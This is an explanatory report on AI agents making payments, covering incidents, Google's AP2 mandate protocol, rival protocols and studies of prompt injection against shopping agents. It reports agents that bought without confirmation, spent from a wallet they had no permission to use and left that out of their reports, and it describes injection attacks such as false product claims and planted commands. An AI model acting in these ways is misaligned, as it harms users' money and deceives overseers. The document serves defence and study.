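Access to a payment method is enough for an agent to misuse it. The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT's new 'agent' manage my life* (2025) describes how columnist Geoffrey Fowler asked Operator, an early OpenAI agent, to find the cheapest dozen eggs for delivery. Operator needed Fowler's logins to search the grocery sites, and those accounts had saved cards. It bought a dozen without asking him. The eggs cost $13.19, and fees and a tip brought the total to $31.43, which Operator misreported as $19.68.

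OpenAI said that Operator should have asked for confirmation and had fallen short of its safeguards. The safeguard failed because Operator already had access to the cards, and only the model's own behaviour could prevent it from checking out without confirmation. In the later ChatGPT Wallet, the card network issues a token only after the user approves, so the safeguard doesn't depend on the model asking.

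A more capable agent may look for a payment method that nobody gave it. *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) describes an internal research model that OpenAI asked to update a crypto trading app and run it on a test network, where fees are paid in tokens with little real value. The model had no funded wallet and no permission to spend. When it couldn't get free tokens, it wrote a script to check 362 wallet addresses whose recovery phrases, the words that unlock a wallet, were public. The model found a wallet with enough tokens and used them.

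According to its logs, the model considered whether it had permission and concluded that the spending was acceptable because the phrase was public and the tokens had no cash value. It then left the spending out of its final report. The incident shows that an agent may find a wallet even if its tools don't include one. Whether the model would have taken real money is unclear, since its reasoning relied on the tokens being worthless.

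An agent can pay twice by mistake if a reply is lost. Suppose the store charges the firm's card $115 but the connection drops before the receipt arrives. The agent's tool returns an error, and the model tries again, as it usually does after an error. Payment software normally prevents a second charge by attaching the same identifier to every attempt at one purchase, so the processor can recognise a repeat. That fails if the agent starts a new checkout, which creates a new identifier, or gives up and buys from another store. On a blockchain, resending the same signed payment is usually harmless, but signing a new one moves the money again. The remedy is to have the agent check whether the first payment went through before it retries. This risk is an inference from how payment software works, and none of the documented losses below involves it.

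Small payments can also add up when an agent gets stuck repeating a request. If it pays one cent for a data request every two seconds, it spends $432 in a day, though no single payment comes near a $120 limit. Only a cap on total spending will stop this. Some programmable crypto wallets can enforce such a cap, which also helps against structuring, where someone deliberately splits a payment to stay under the limit.

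Most known cases of runaway spending involve the bill for the AI model itself. *Is OpenClaw Safe?*, from the card company Privacy.com, mentions one user who spent over $3,600 in a month and another who spent $200 in a day. OpenClaw sends the full conversation with every call, so each step costs more than the one before. If every step adds the same amount of text and there is no discount for repeated text, 100 calls together cost 5,050 times as much as the first. Gadget Review's *AI Agent Gets Credit Card Access, Immediately Leaks Passwords, Fails Spectacularly* describes a test agent that used more than $100 of processing trying to buy 50 paperclips. The agent kept trying even though anti-bot checks blocked every purchase.

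A trading bot called Lobstar Wilde made the largest mistake on record. Its creator, OpenAI employee Nik Pash, gave it a wallet with $50,000 in the cryptocurrency SOL on 20 February 2026, according to ForkLog. Strangers then created a token in the bot's name, and the bot came to hold about 5% of the supply. When a user on X asked for 4 SOL to treat an uncle's tetanus, the bot sent all of those tokens. Finance Magnates' *AI Crypto Bot “Accidentally” Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet* reports that the intended transfer was 52,439 tokens, but the bot sent about 52,439,000.

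Based on the reported values of the whole transfer, the intended gift was worth about $250 to $440. A slip of exactly three decimal places would be unlikely to match the bot's entire balance by chance, so the bot may have misread its balance. Either way, a cap on the value of each transfer would have blocked it.

### How much money has been lost

| Date | What the agent did | Amount | Recovered |
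|---|---|---|---|
| 7 February 2025 | Operator bought eggs when asked only to find them | $31.43 | None reported |
| 20–23 February 2026 | Lobstar Wilde sent a stranger all its tokens | $250,000–$441,000 | None reported |
| 4 May 2026 | Bankr's bot sent tokens from Grok's wallet to an attacker | $155,000–$200,000 | 80%; the rest under discussion |
| 26 June 2026 | OpenAI's research model spent test tokens from a wallet it had no permission to use | Almost nothing | None reported |

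The date of the egg purchase comes from the AI Incident Database, and the higher figure for Lobstar Wilde comes from the OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026). The two crypto cases account for nearly all the money in the table. The Lobstar Wilde figures overstate what anyone could have collected, because so few people were buying the token that the recipient could reportedly sell only about $40,000 worth.

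Very few incidents are publicly documented, and the only ordinary consumer purchase among them cost $31.43 and happened before most of today's shopping agents existed. There are reports of larger purchases, but with little evidence. Sujith's *OpenClaw agent bought an $8000 tutorial by mistake* describes a "confirmed report" of more than $8,000 spent on online courses but doesn't say who lost the money. Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?*, a November 2026 article advising consumers on unwanted agent purchases, opens with a hypothetical parcel and gives no real case.

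Losses may be rare, since agents still place few orders and the leading products ask before they buy. But many losses would never become public. A customer who gets a refund for the wrong cartridge has no reason to report it, and a bank may record a disputed agent purchase as an ordinary card dispute. Even the people responsible for the agent may not notice some losses. OpenAI had the full logs of its research model's run but took three months to find the unauthorised spending, in an audit on 25 September.

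## How does a payment system check that an agent may pay?

The bank that approves the toner firm's $115 card payment can't check what the office manager asked for, because an ordinary card payment doesn't include that information. A store or bank that wants to check needs evidence of permission that the agent can't produce by itself.

Google designed the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) to provide that evidence and announced it in September 2025. Version 0.2 followed in April 2026. According to Google's *We’re donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*, this version lets an agent pay while the user is away, for example to buy scarce tickets the moment they go on sale.

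AP2 has two kinds of mandate. A Checkout Mandate covers what the agent may buy and goes to the store. A Payment Mandate covers what the agent may pay and goes to the companies that handle the money. Because the two are separate, the wallet provider doesn't have to learn what is in the cart.

Both rely on digital signatures and hashes. To sign a record, the signer uses a private key that nobody else has, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. If someone changes even one character of the record, the check fails. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a record. The same record always gives the same hash, and in practice no two records share one.

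### The five roles

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the specification itself, defines five roles. One company can fill several of them.

- The shopping agent finds the toner, builds the cart and places the order.
- The trusted surface is a screen, for example in a wallet app, where the user reads a mandate and approves it.
- The merchant is the store, which signs the cart and checks the Checkout Mandate.
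- The credential provider, usually a wallet, checks the Payment Mandate and releases a payment token.
- The merchant payment processor checks that the token belongs to this cart, then takes the payment.

The card network may check the Payment Mandate too. Stores, wallets and processors may use language models to communicate, but ordinary code must perform every check. The trusted surface can't use a language model, because a seller could trick the model into showing the user one cart and having another signed.

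### When the user approves the cart

Suppose the office manager stays at the screen until the toner order is complete. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* sets out the purchase roughly as follows:

1. The agent fills a cart, and the store signs the final version with its items, prices and total.
2. The agent picks a payment method from the wallet and drafts both mandates. Each contains the hash of the cart that the store signed.
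3. The trusted surface shows the manager the order and the payment. The manager approves, perhaps with a fingerprint, and the surface signs both mandates.
4. The agent sends the Payment Mandate to the wallet provider, which checks it and returns a token.
5. The agent sends the token and the Checkout Mandate to the store, which compares the mandate with its current cart.
6. The store's processor confirms that the Payment Mandate contains the same cart hash, and takes the payment. The processor and the store each return a signed receipt.

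These are closed mandates because they authorise one specific cart and amount. The shared hash links them, so a Payment Mandate for the toner cannot be used for any other order.

The AP2 specification acknowledges that an ordinary online checkout can often replace this procedure, since the user sees the final cart either way. AP2 adds a signed record that all sides can consult in a dispute.

How much that record proves depends on whose key signed it. In one arrangement, a bank or another issuer gives the user a digital credential, which is used to sign the record when the user approves. In the other, the company that provides the agent signs with its own key after the user approves on its screen. This is simpler to set up, but the signature shows only that the company says the user agreed, so every store and wallet must decide whether to trust each agent company. AP2 requires the company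 to prevent the agent from accessing that key.

### When the user is away

Nobody at the toner firm reviews the order before it goes through, so the firm needs AP2's other procedure. The manager signs open mandates, which set limits before a cart exists. The agent drafts these limits from the manager's request, and the trusted surface shows them to the manager, who can leave after approving them.

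The limits can specify the allowed stores, products and payment methods, a range for the amount and a range of dates. AP2 recommends that a mandate expire as soon as the task allows, and the mandates in its examples last an hour.

Each open mandate also contains the agent's public key. Once the store has signed a cart that fits the limits, the agent fills in the closed mandates and signs them with the matching private key. The wallet provider, the store and the processor then check that the user or agent company approved the limits and named this key, and that the holder of this key approved the cart. A thief who copies the open mandates can't use them without the agent's private key.

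Giving the language model free use of that key would be risky. AP2's documentation suggests having the model request a signature through a tool call, so that ordinary code can inspect the closed mandate before signing it.

Two further hashes link the records. The open Payment Mandate contains the hash of the open Checkout Mandate, so nobody can combine the payment limits from one task with the shopping list from another. Each closed mandate contains the hash of its own open mandate.

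The agent doesn't have to reveal every limit to everyone. If the manager approved five stores, the agent can show each store only its own entry, so the store doesn't learn which rivals were on the list.

A store or wallet must treat any limit it doesn't recognise as a failed check. It can then return an error that brings the manager back to approve the actual cart. A store can also request this approval if it isn't sure what the user wants, for example when the mandate describes a product without giving its exact number.

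### Which check fails when someone changes the order

Suppose the store is called Inkwell. The manager signs an open Payment Mandate that allows payment only to Inkwell and only up to $120. The open Checkout Mandate also names Inkwell but lists no products. Inkwell signs a cart for $115, and the agent signs closed mandates for that cart.

| What happens next | Why it fails | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
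| Someone adds a $5 gift card to the cart that Inkwell signed | The cart's hash no longer matches the Checkout Mandate | Inkwell |
| Inkwell raises the delivery charge, and the agent signs for a new total of $140 | The amount is over $120 | Wallet provider |
| A planted instruction sends the agent to another store | The payee is not Inkwell | Wallet provider |
| A thief uses the $115 Payment Mandate for a different cart | The mandate contains the hash of the toner cart | Payment processor |
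| A thief copies the open mandates and signs a new order | The signature doesn't match the agent's public key | Wallet provider and store |
| Someone pairs the closed Payment Mandate with an open one that allows $1,000 | The closed mandate contains the hash of the $120 one | Wallet provider |

The gift card passes every check if a planted instruction makes the agent add it to the cart before Inkwell signs. The total is then exactly $120, the payee is correct, and the agent signs mandates with the new cart's hash.

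To block the gift card, the manager also has to approve a list of products. AP2 checks both the items and their quantities against that list. If the mandate allows one cartridge, a cart that also contains a gift card fails.

But Inkwell runs that check itself, and the wallet provider normally doesn't see the cart, so a dishonest store could ignore the mismatch and take the payment. The mismatch could still be found afterwards in the signed records, because AP2's dispute procedure repeats the store's checks.

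### Limiting the damage from a tricked agent

AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* calls preventing prompt injection (planted instructions) "infeasible" and tells developers to treat every language model and agent as a potential attacker. That seems a sensible starting point, since Gray Swan's trained attacker could still get past a recent model with its filters on.

The protocol is instead designed to cap what a tricked agent can spend. With the mandates above, the toner firm can lose at most $120, and only to Inkwell. A mandate that allowed $2,000 at any office supplier would pass the same checks but protect the firm far less. The agent also drafts the limits, so if a seller has already tricked it into making them too loose, the manager has to notice. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) points out that signatures protect a transaction's data only after signing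 and don't protect the material that shaped it.

An agent that buys toner every month can reuse one open mandate if the manager allows it. The mandate can set how often the agent may use it, the maximum number of uses and a total budget. The budget can guard against runaway small payments and structuring by capping total spending, but only if the companies that check the mandate keep a running total of what the agent has spent.

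All the software involved must also use the same unit for amounts. AP2's *Payment Mandate* defines the amount range in whole cents, and one example writes a $200 limit as 20000. But another example in the same document gives a maximum of 100.50, and the budget example is 1000.00. Both appear to be in dollars. If the agent writes the firm's $120 limit as 12000 and the wallet reads that as dollars, the cap becomes $12,000. This ambiguity is odd in a system that relies mainly on a numeric limit for protection, though a developer would probably catch the error in testing.

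There is very little evidence of how AP2 performs in real use. Aviv and colleagues found no complete public deployment to test, so they built their own. AP2's sample programs use mock payment companies. The checks in the table follow from the published rules and well-understood cryptography, but a store or wallet still has to implement them correctly.

### Older names for the mandates

Articles about the first version of AP2 mention Intent, Cart and Payment Mandates. They correspond only roughly to the present ones.

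| Version 0.1 | Version 0.2 |
|---|---|
| Intent Mandate: what the user wants, before a cart exists | Open Checkout Mandate, with the payment limits in an open Payment Mandate |
| Cart Mandate: the store's signed offer, for the user to approve | Closed Checkout Mandate, which contains the store's signed cart |
| Payment Mandate: permission to pay for the cart | Closed Payment Mandate |

The data format changed as well. According to the documentation for FARIGATE, a product that verifies agents' payments, early coverage described a different type of credential from the one version 0.2 uses. Software written for the old mandates can't simply accept the new ones under another name, because a verifier must match the exact type and version label.

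### What other protocols sign and check

AP2 doesn't cover searching a catalogue or filling a cart, and it leaves moving money to existing payment systems. Other protocols do some of those jobs, and some overlap with AP2. In the table below, the entries for Visa, Agent Pay, the Agentic Commerce Protocol and x402 describe the designs as their developers introduced them in 2025.

| Protocol | What someone signs or issues | Who checks it | What it leaves out |
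|---|---|---|---|
| AP2 (Google) | Store signs the cart; user, agent company or agent signs the mandates | Store, wallet provider, network, processor | Shopping and moving the money |
| Trusted Agent Protocol (Visa) | Agent signs its requests to a store's website | Store or its web security provider | The user's limits |
| Agent Pay (Mastercard) | Mastercard issues a card token to a registered agent | Mastercard and the card's issuer | A signed record of the user's request |
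| Verifiable Intent (Mastercard and Google) | Signed evidence of what the user authorised | Companies involved in the payment or a dispute | Moving the money |
| Agentic Commerce Protocol (OpenAI and Stripe) | Payment provider issues a token for one seller, with a maximum amount and an expiry time | Payment provider | The user's own signature |
| Universal Commerce Protocol (Google) | Cart signature and AP2 mandates, if both sides support them | Same companies as in AP2 | Signed permission, when either side lacks that support |
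| x402 (Coinbase) | Buyer's wallet signs a transfer of an exact amount to one address | Seller or a service it uses, then the ledger | The user's limits and what the money buys |

Visa's protocol helps a store tell a legitimate agent from a hostile bot. The agent signs each web request, and the signature covers the site's address, a short time window and a label indicating whether the agent is browsing or paying. The store checks the signature using the agent's public key, which it looks up in a directory that Visa runs. A valid signature identifies the agent, but an agent misled by a planted instruction can still produce one.

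The Visa design has one practical advantage over AP2, which is that it works on a store's ordinary web pages, where most agent orders take place. It could therefore keep a store's bot filters from rejecting the firm's toner order.

Agent Pay lets the bank see that a registered agent is making the payment, and Verifiable Intent adds evidence of the user's permission. Nishant Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets authentication standards, says that AP2 standardises how users define their consent and pass it to an agent, while Verifiable Intent standardises how others verify that consent as evidence.

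OpenAI and Stripe's protocol stops an overcharge much as AP2 does. If the token has a $120 maximum, the payment provider refuses a $140 charge. But the user signs nothing, so the store and the payment provider rely on the agent company's assurance that the user agreed, much as they do in AP2 when that company signs the mandates.

The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) covers the wider purchase, including the cart and order updates, and can carry AP2 mandates. According to UCP's *AP2 Mandates*, the mandates apply only if both the store and the agent's platform declare support, so an order that arrives over UCP may carry none. When both declare support, the platform's signature must cover the store's signature on the cart, which ties the approval to the store's exact offer. AP2's documentation recommends adding mandates for purchases made while the user is absent.

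### How x402 works

x402 takes its name from a web status code, 402, which means "Payment Required". Its designers had small, immediate purchases in mind, such as a single data request. Suppose the firm's agent wants to check that a cartridge fits, and a data company sells its compatibility table for one cent.

The agent requests the table, and the company's server replies with code 402, a price, the token it accepts and the address to pay. The agent's wallet signs a transfer of exactly one cent to that address, with a deadline and a number that works only once. The agent then repeats its request with the signature attached. The data company, or a payment service acting for it, checks the signature and the wallet's balance and submits the transfer to the ledger. The company's server returns the table.

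Once the wallet has signed, raising the price or redirecting the money invalidates the signature. But if an attacker changed the address before the wallet signed, the signature is still valid. It also doesn't show whether the office manager wanted the table or how many requests the agent had already made.

The wallet can enforce its own limits, or the limits can come from AP2 mandates. AP2's documentation includes a sample in which an agent makes an x402 payment under open mandates while the user is away. The mandates show what the user allowed, and x402 moves the money.

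### Where the standards stood in late 2026

Google has handed AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, which is best known for passkeys, a replacement for passwords. On 28 April, the FIDO Alliance (2026) announced that it was dividing its work on agents between two groups. The authentication group, with chairs from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI, covers how a user delegates tasks to an agent without sharing a password. The payments group, with chairs from Mastercard and Visa, is writing specifications for purchases by agents. It started from AP2 and Verifiable Intent, but its members can change both.

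The FIDO Alliance's *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions* describes those specifications as still in development. In September, Andrew Shikiar, the alliance's chief executive, wrote in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026) that the question of who or what is behind an agent's transaction, and how to confirm it, remained unresolved.

EMVCo, the card industry's technical standards body for chip cards, has also released a draft framework for card payments by agents and asked for comments. The framework aims to let the companies in a card payment see what the consumer authorised the agent to do, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026). Stores, banks and networks don't routinely exchange that information today. With it, the toner firm's bank could compare the $115 charge with the manager's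 request instead of checking only the card.

Stores will probably have to support several protocols for some time. PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) warns them against waiting for one protocol to become the standard. *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable* (McConvey, September 2026) reports that the two card networks and Ant International, a payments company, are trying to make their protocols work together. A store can accept mandates now by building on AP2 0.2, but it should expect to update its software, because its existing checks would reject the new version label on an incompatible revision of a mandate.

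## Why can a correctly signed payment still be wrong?

A valid signature on a mandate shows that the holder of a key approved a record and that nobody has changed it since, but it doesn't show why the record contains one cartridge rather than another. Suppose Inkwell, the store in the toner example, lists two cartridges that fit the firm's printer and print the same number of pages, one for $60 and one for $104. Inkwell adds a false sentence to the $104 listing: "The maker has stopped selling the $60 model, and this one replaces it." The agent relies on it, puts the $104 cartridge in the cart and signs for a total of $115, including shipping and tax. Every signature and hash is correct and the total is under the firm's $120 limit, but the firm has spent $44 more than it had to.

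The mandates don't contain the false sentence. Listings, tool results and messages between agents reach the model before anyone signs, but AP2's signatures protect only the final cart and permissions. Aviv and colleagues point out that even a mathematical proof that the protocol is secure doesn't cover a tricked agent if the proof models only the signed records.

### A false fact is harder to refuse than a command

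*Whispers of Wealth*, an early attack study of AP2, tested an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Flash on a single task, finding basketball shoes for outdoor use, with ten trials per condition. When a product description contained a hidden command, the agent put the attacker's shoes first in all ten trials. It never did so with clean descriptions. In a second attack, a malicious user tried to get other customers' data and succeeded in two of ten trials. This shows that the attack can work, but with so few trials, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 51%.

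In *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026) extended this work to 390 attack scenarios and ran them against unmodified sample code from AP2 0.2. In their scenarios, the user is honest and the attacker is a merchant who writes its own listings and signs its own carts.

| Attack | What the merchant's text does | Model | Trials | Success rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
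| Vault Whisper | Tells the agent to look up another customer's saved cards | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 50 | 90% (79–96%) |
| Branded Whisper | Tells the agent to alter the cart, for example by adding an item or raising a price | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 50 | 56% (42–69%) |
| Selection Whisper | States a false fact that makes the dearer product look like the right choice | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 90 | 73.3% (63–81%) |

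These rates come from small, cheap models with no defence in place. The first two also come from the last of three rounds in which the researchers reworded the attacks. Vault Whisper started at 32% and Branded Whisper at 14%. A real merchant can reword a listing as often as it likes, so the final figures seem a fair guide to how often a persistent attacker would succeed, but a first attempt would succeed much less often. The 73.3% is for the successor to the model that AP2's sample agents specify. The attack succeeded against the specified model in 23.3% of trials.

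Developers train models to distrust commands in tool results, and a command to look up somebody's cards doesn't belong in a product description. But the sentence about the $60 cartridge contains no command. Honest sellers often write similar sentences, and an agent that ignored them would keep trying to order goods that no longer exist. The model therefore has to judge whether the claim is true, usually with the seller as its only source.

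In these tests, models acted on false facts more often than they obeyed planted commands. Claude Sonnet 4.6 obeyed a planted command to promote a product in 7 of 90 scenarios, but acted on a false fact in 9 of 32. Recent Claude Opus models obeyed the command about 4% of the time. Across 27 models from six organisations, the false fact worked in 71.8% of trials. The commands and the false facts were tested in different scenarios, so the comparison shows the direction of the effect better than its size.

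Selection Whisper worked on all 17 Google models tested, with success rates from 23.3% to 73.3%. It succeeded in 41.1% of trials on GPT-5.5 but only 1.2% on Claude Opus 5, which typically declined to recommend the unfamiliar premium brand, checked the stock with the merchant or suggested a third product. So a model can learn to verify a seller's claims. A more capable model won't necessarily do this, since the attack succeeded far more often on Gemini 2.5 Pro (61.9%) than on the small model in AP2's samples. (Gemini 2.5 Pro first appeared to score zero because a length limit cut off its answers before the product's name.) The test included no GPT-6 or Claude Fable models, which may do better.

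Even if some models resist, a store or wallet that accepts AP2 mandates can't choose which model the buyer's agent runs on. Switching to a different protocol wouldn't remove the weakness either. In two agent systems unrelated to AP2, one false sentence in a listing made the agent choose the more expensive product in 30 of 30 and 29 of 30 trials. The agent never chose that product from listings without the false sentence.

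Louck and colleagues also tried Google's consumer assistant. It rejected the false sentence in all eight trials when they pasted it into the chat, but recommended the more expensive product in all 12 trials when they had it fetch a web page containing the same sentence. Anthropic reported the opposite weakness in Claude Opus 5.5, which trusted pasted text too much. Trusting fetched text is worse for shopping, because an agent fetches most listings itself. A premium version of the assistant followed the page in 11 of 13 trials, although in one of the other two it correctly identified the text as an injection test.

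### Where AP2 has nothing to check

AP2 is designed on the expectation that agents will be tricked. Its security document says that the limits in a mandate keep the worst-case harm "strictly bounded" even when the model chooses badly, but this works only if someone writes the limits.

AP2's sample code contains two shopping agents. The one for purchases while the user is away fills in a list of allowed payees and an amount range. The one for purchases with the user present leaves the constraints out of both mandates. The checking software then finds no violation in the empty list of constraints and approves. According to the software's own tests, this is the intended behavior. Louck and colleagues ran their attacks on the second agent.

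The omission is deliberate, because in that procedure the user approves the finished cart. But the approval screen shows the office manager only a $104 cartridge that fits the printer, not that the $60 one is still for sale. Developers also tend to build on sample code, and one who starts from this agent and later drops the approval step would have neither user approval nor a limit.

The checks also miss the lookup of saved cards, in this case because it happens before there is a cart, when no mandate exists for it to violate. To offer the user a choice of cards, the sample agent calls the wallet with the user's email address. If a planted command makes the agent repeat the call with another customer's address, the sample wallet returns that customer's payment methods as labels such as "Mastercard ending in 4242". A label isn't enough to pay with, but it is still another customer's data.

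A wallet can prevent this by checking that the address belongs to the logged-in customer. Louck and colleagues reported the flaw to Google, which accepted it as a moderate-severity bug and assigned an engineer. The attack still worked on the current sample code when they wrote their paper.

### How the set-up changes the risk

Sellers' listings are only one source of unsigned material. AP2 doesn't prescribe how companies arrange their agents and tools, and Aviv and colleagues found that the arrangement determines which attacks are possible. They distinguish five.

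| Arrangement | What it adds for an attacker |
|---|---|
| One agent on each side | Messages from the seller's agent |
| The same, with a separate tool server for each side | Descriptions and results of that side's tools |
| Several sub-agents on each side | A faulty sub-agent that misleads the others |
| A marketplace between the buyer and many sellers | Sellers that the mandate doesn't name |
| One tool server for both sides | A single point that influences buyer and seller |

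When buyer and seller use separate tools, each can catch some of the other's errors. Suppose instead that the firm's agent and Inkwell's agent both get delivery charges from the same server. If an attacker takes over that server and raises the charge by $5, Inkwell signs the higher total, and the firm's agent checks it against the same false figure. Their agreement is no longer evidence that the charge is right. The server could also pass information between the two sides. A seller that learned of the firm's $120 limit could set a price just below it.

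A marketplace weakens a different safeguard, the list of allowed payees. The mandate names the marketplace, but the marketplace decides which of its sellers supplies the toner, at what price and with what fees. If the list contains only the marketplace, the agent can still buy from any seller on it. If the cartridge turns out to be fake, the signed records identify the marketplace but may not show who sold the cartridge.

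Across these arrangements, Aviv and colleagues catalogued 48 threats. Ten involve misleading the agent or distorting what a mandate means, and nine make an action look as if someone else had authorised it. Another 13 start with compromised software, directories or connections. Nine exploit confusion about a transaction's state, including by reusing old mandates, and the remaining seven leave gaps in the evidence. To check for omissions, the team ran a separate threat-modelling tool on each arrangement. It found 32 of the 48 threats and no others.

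The team demonstrated five attacks on its own testbed. In the most instructive one, a user asks an agent to buy a camera for no more than $50 and leaves. The attack needs three things to go wrong:

1. A software update has loosened the instructions of the sub-agent that should flag any amount above the user's limit.
2. The merchant's catalogue states that a $50 purchase may need authorisation for up to $80.
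3. The merchant's quote tool returns a range of $50 to $80 and no payee, so the agent drafts a mandate with an $80 ceiling that allows payment to anyone.

The user sees a camera that should cost $50, with the $80 limit described as headroom, and approves because no warning appears. The merchant then charges $80 for the same camera. AP2 enforces the signed $80 limit, but the limit should have been $50. A few lines of ordinary code could stop this by comparing the limit in the mandate with the amount the user gave. The attack also relies on the user approving $80 after asking for $50, and some people would notice the difference.

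The other four demonstrations exploit weaknesses in the surrounding software:

- On a shared tool server, a competitor registers a tool under nearly the same name as a store's quote tool. Some requests reach it by mistake, and it uses the transaction numbers in them to call wallet functions meant for others.
- A merchant retrieves payment tokens that belong to a rival's customers, because the wallet service stores all its clients' tokens together.
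- An attacker offers an address that differs from the real one by a single character, which makes the agent fall back to AP2 0.1 and lose the newer protections.
- A thief with a stolen card runs an agent that labels its own payment low-risk and so avoids an extra identity check.

Whether the last attack works depends on how a company has implemented AP2. In the AP2 Payment Mandate specification, the approval screen's software collects the risk signals, which are part of the signed record. In the sample code, however, the agent supplies them in a field it can change. The results of all five demonstrations may likewise depend on the implementation, because the researchers built both the attacks and the system they attacked. The demonstrations show that the attacks can work, but not how many real deployments will have the same weaknesses.

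Eight of the 48 threats scored High in at least one arrangement. The score is the average of a standard rating for software vulnerabilities and a rating for features specific to agents, multiplied by 0.97 because nobody has yet seen these attacks in real use. For false or malicious text that reaches the agent before signing, the score is (8.3 + 6.5) / 2 × 0.97, or about 7.2. High starts at 7.0, so a small drop in either rating would make this threat Medium.

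One person assigned the original scores. Eight independent raters from universities and companies then each assessed 15 threats from a sample of 25. They filled in the underlying ratings without calculating a score, and 111 of the 120 resulting severity bands matched the originals. Agreement among the raters was 0.984 by Gwet's AC2, where 1 is perfect. It was 0.802 by Krippendorff's alpha, with an interval from 0.52 to 0.98 that leaves much more room for doubt. The check shows that different people can apply the formula consistently, but not that the formula measures danger correctly. The bands are also wide enough to hide some disagreement, since anything from 4.0 to 6.9 counts as Medium.

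Aviv and colleagues also built a scanner that developers can run on their own AP2 software. In the testbed, it found all six weaknesses that applied to the shared tool server, but in the arrangement with several sub-agents, it missed the false or malicious text in every run.

### One permission, used twice

A correctly signed mandate can also be wrong if it is sent twice. If the agent gets no reply from Inkwell and resends its mandate for $115, the signature is still valid and the mandate hasn't expired. A store that checks only the signature and expiry date will charge the firm twice.

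*Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues at eBay, 2026) explains why agents make such replays likely. Agents retry after errors, run several tasks at once and hand work to other agents, and an outsider might copy a valid mandate from the logs that developers keep. A replayed mandate may go to the same store again, or be used at a different store or for a different task.

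Lan and colleagues propose a checkpoint in front of the store's payment system that adds two tests:

- The mandate contains a number that works once. The checkpoint looks the number up and marks it as used in a single step, so two requests that arrive together can't both succeed.
- The mandate also contains a hash of the task, the agent, the merchant and the permitted action. The checkpoint recomputes the hash from the actual request and rejects any mismatch.

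Both tests are needed, because a single-use number doesn't stop a thief who uses the mandate first in the wrong place, and the hash doesn't stop someone from reusing it in the right place. In a simulation with a mock store, the two together blocked every attack and took about 3.8 milliseconds at 10,000 requests a second. The short processing time is the more useful finding, since the tests check for exactly what the simulated attacks do and could be expected to block them.

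The eBay study dates from February 2026, before AP2 0.2 added its own protections. A closed mandate now works only for one signed cart, which largely prevents its use at another store. An agent can still sign several closed mandates under one open mandate. For example, it might start a new checkout after a reply is lost, and the new mandate would have a new number that no checkpoint has on record.

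AP2 requires the model-driven part of the agent not to sign a second overlapping mandate until it has a receipt rejecting the first, and the model must not be able to alter that receipt. Wallets, card networks and payment processors may reject overlapping mandates but don't have to. The duty to prevent overlap therefore falls mainly on the part of the agent that an attacker can trick, which is odd for a protocol that treats agents as potential attackers. The AP2 *Checkout Mandate* specification doesn't yet support splitting one shopping list across several checkouts, and states that any future version would have to prevent duplicate orders.

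On a card network, the wallet provider can compare a payment with the mandate before any money moves, but a blockchain checks only what the wallet signed. In the usual x402 stablecoin payment, the signature doesn't specify which order the money is for or who may submit the payment to the ledger.

*Signed but Unbound* (You, Joshi and colleagues, University of Notre Dame, 2026) examined 26,653 payments in USDC, a dollar stablecoin, on Coinbase's Base network. In 98.7% of them, anyone who held the signature could have submitted the payment. The money could still go only to the named recipient and in the exact amount, so the practical risk is a mix-up between orders. If two customers each owe a data company one cent, the ledger doesn't show whose order a payment settles, and one customer might claim the other's payment. The seller has to rely on its own records to match payments to orders.

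Wallets can fix that without any change to the currency. Each x402 signature already includes a number that works only once, and the wallet can use a hash of the order's terms as that number. Controlling who submits the payment is harder. When a separate service submits payments for an ordinary merchant account, the money has to pass through an extra program on the blockchain, so the wallet shows the user that program's address as the payee instead of the merchant's.

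Better bookkeeping of this kind ensures that the payment matches the mandate, but as Lan and colleagues acknowledge, it can't stop a manipulated agent from using a valid mandate for the wrong purpose.

### What a $120 limit prevents

We can use the toner order to test AP2's claim that limits bound the worst case. Suppose the office manager has signed an open mandate that allows payments of up to $120 each to Inkwell, with no product list and no overall budget.

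| What happens | Do these limits stop it? | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Inkwell raises the total to $140 | Yes | |
| A planted command redirects the payment to another store | Yes, through the list of payees | |
| The agent buys the $104 cartridge after reading that the $60 one is gone | No | A comparison with the cheaper cartridge |
| The cartridge doesn't fit | No | A list of acceptable product numbers, if the list is right |
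| The agent places five orders of $115 each | Not reliably, since each is under $120 | A budget, or a wallet that rejects overlapping mandates |
| The cart contains a subscription that costs $40 for the first delivery | No | A check of the terms, for which AP2 defines no limit |

The limit caps each payment at $120, so the most the firm can lose is $120 times the number of payments that go through. If the manager allows one order a month for a year, that is $1,440. An overall budget of $500 would lower the maximum to $500, provided that somebody tracks the spending. The firm can still lose everything it spends within those limits, because a cartridge that doesn't fit is worth nothing to it.

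Louck and colleagues tested how much properly written limits would have helped against altered carts. A list of allowed payees blocked all 634 redirected payments. A price ceiling blocked all 534 inflated prices, but none of the 597 carts with an extra item that left the total unchanged. The ceiling blocked every inflated price because the researchers set it at exactly the listed price, $349, and the inflated price was $401.35. A ceiling of $420 would have blocked none of them. Buyers rarely know the final price in advance and usually leave room for tax and shipping, as the toner firm did.

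A spending limit also applies to each buyer separately, so it doesn't cap the total a store can gain by misleading many agents. If Inkwell's false sentence leads 1,000 agents to buy the $104 cartridge instead of the $60 one, the store takes in an extra $44,000 without any buyer exceeding the $120 limit.

### Checking the cart instead of the text

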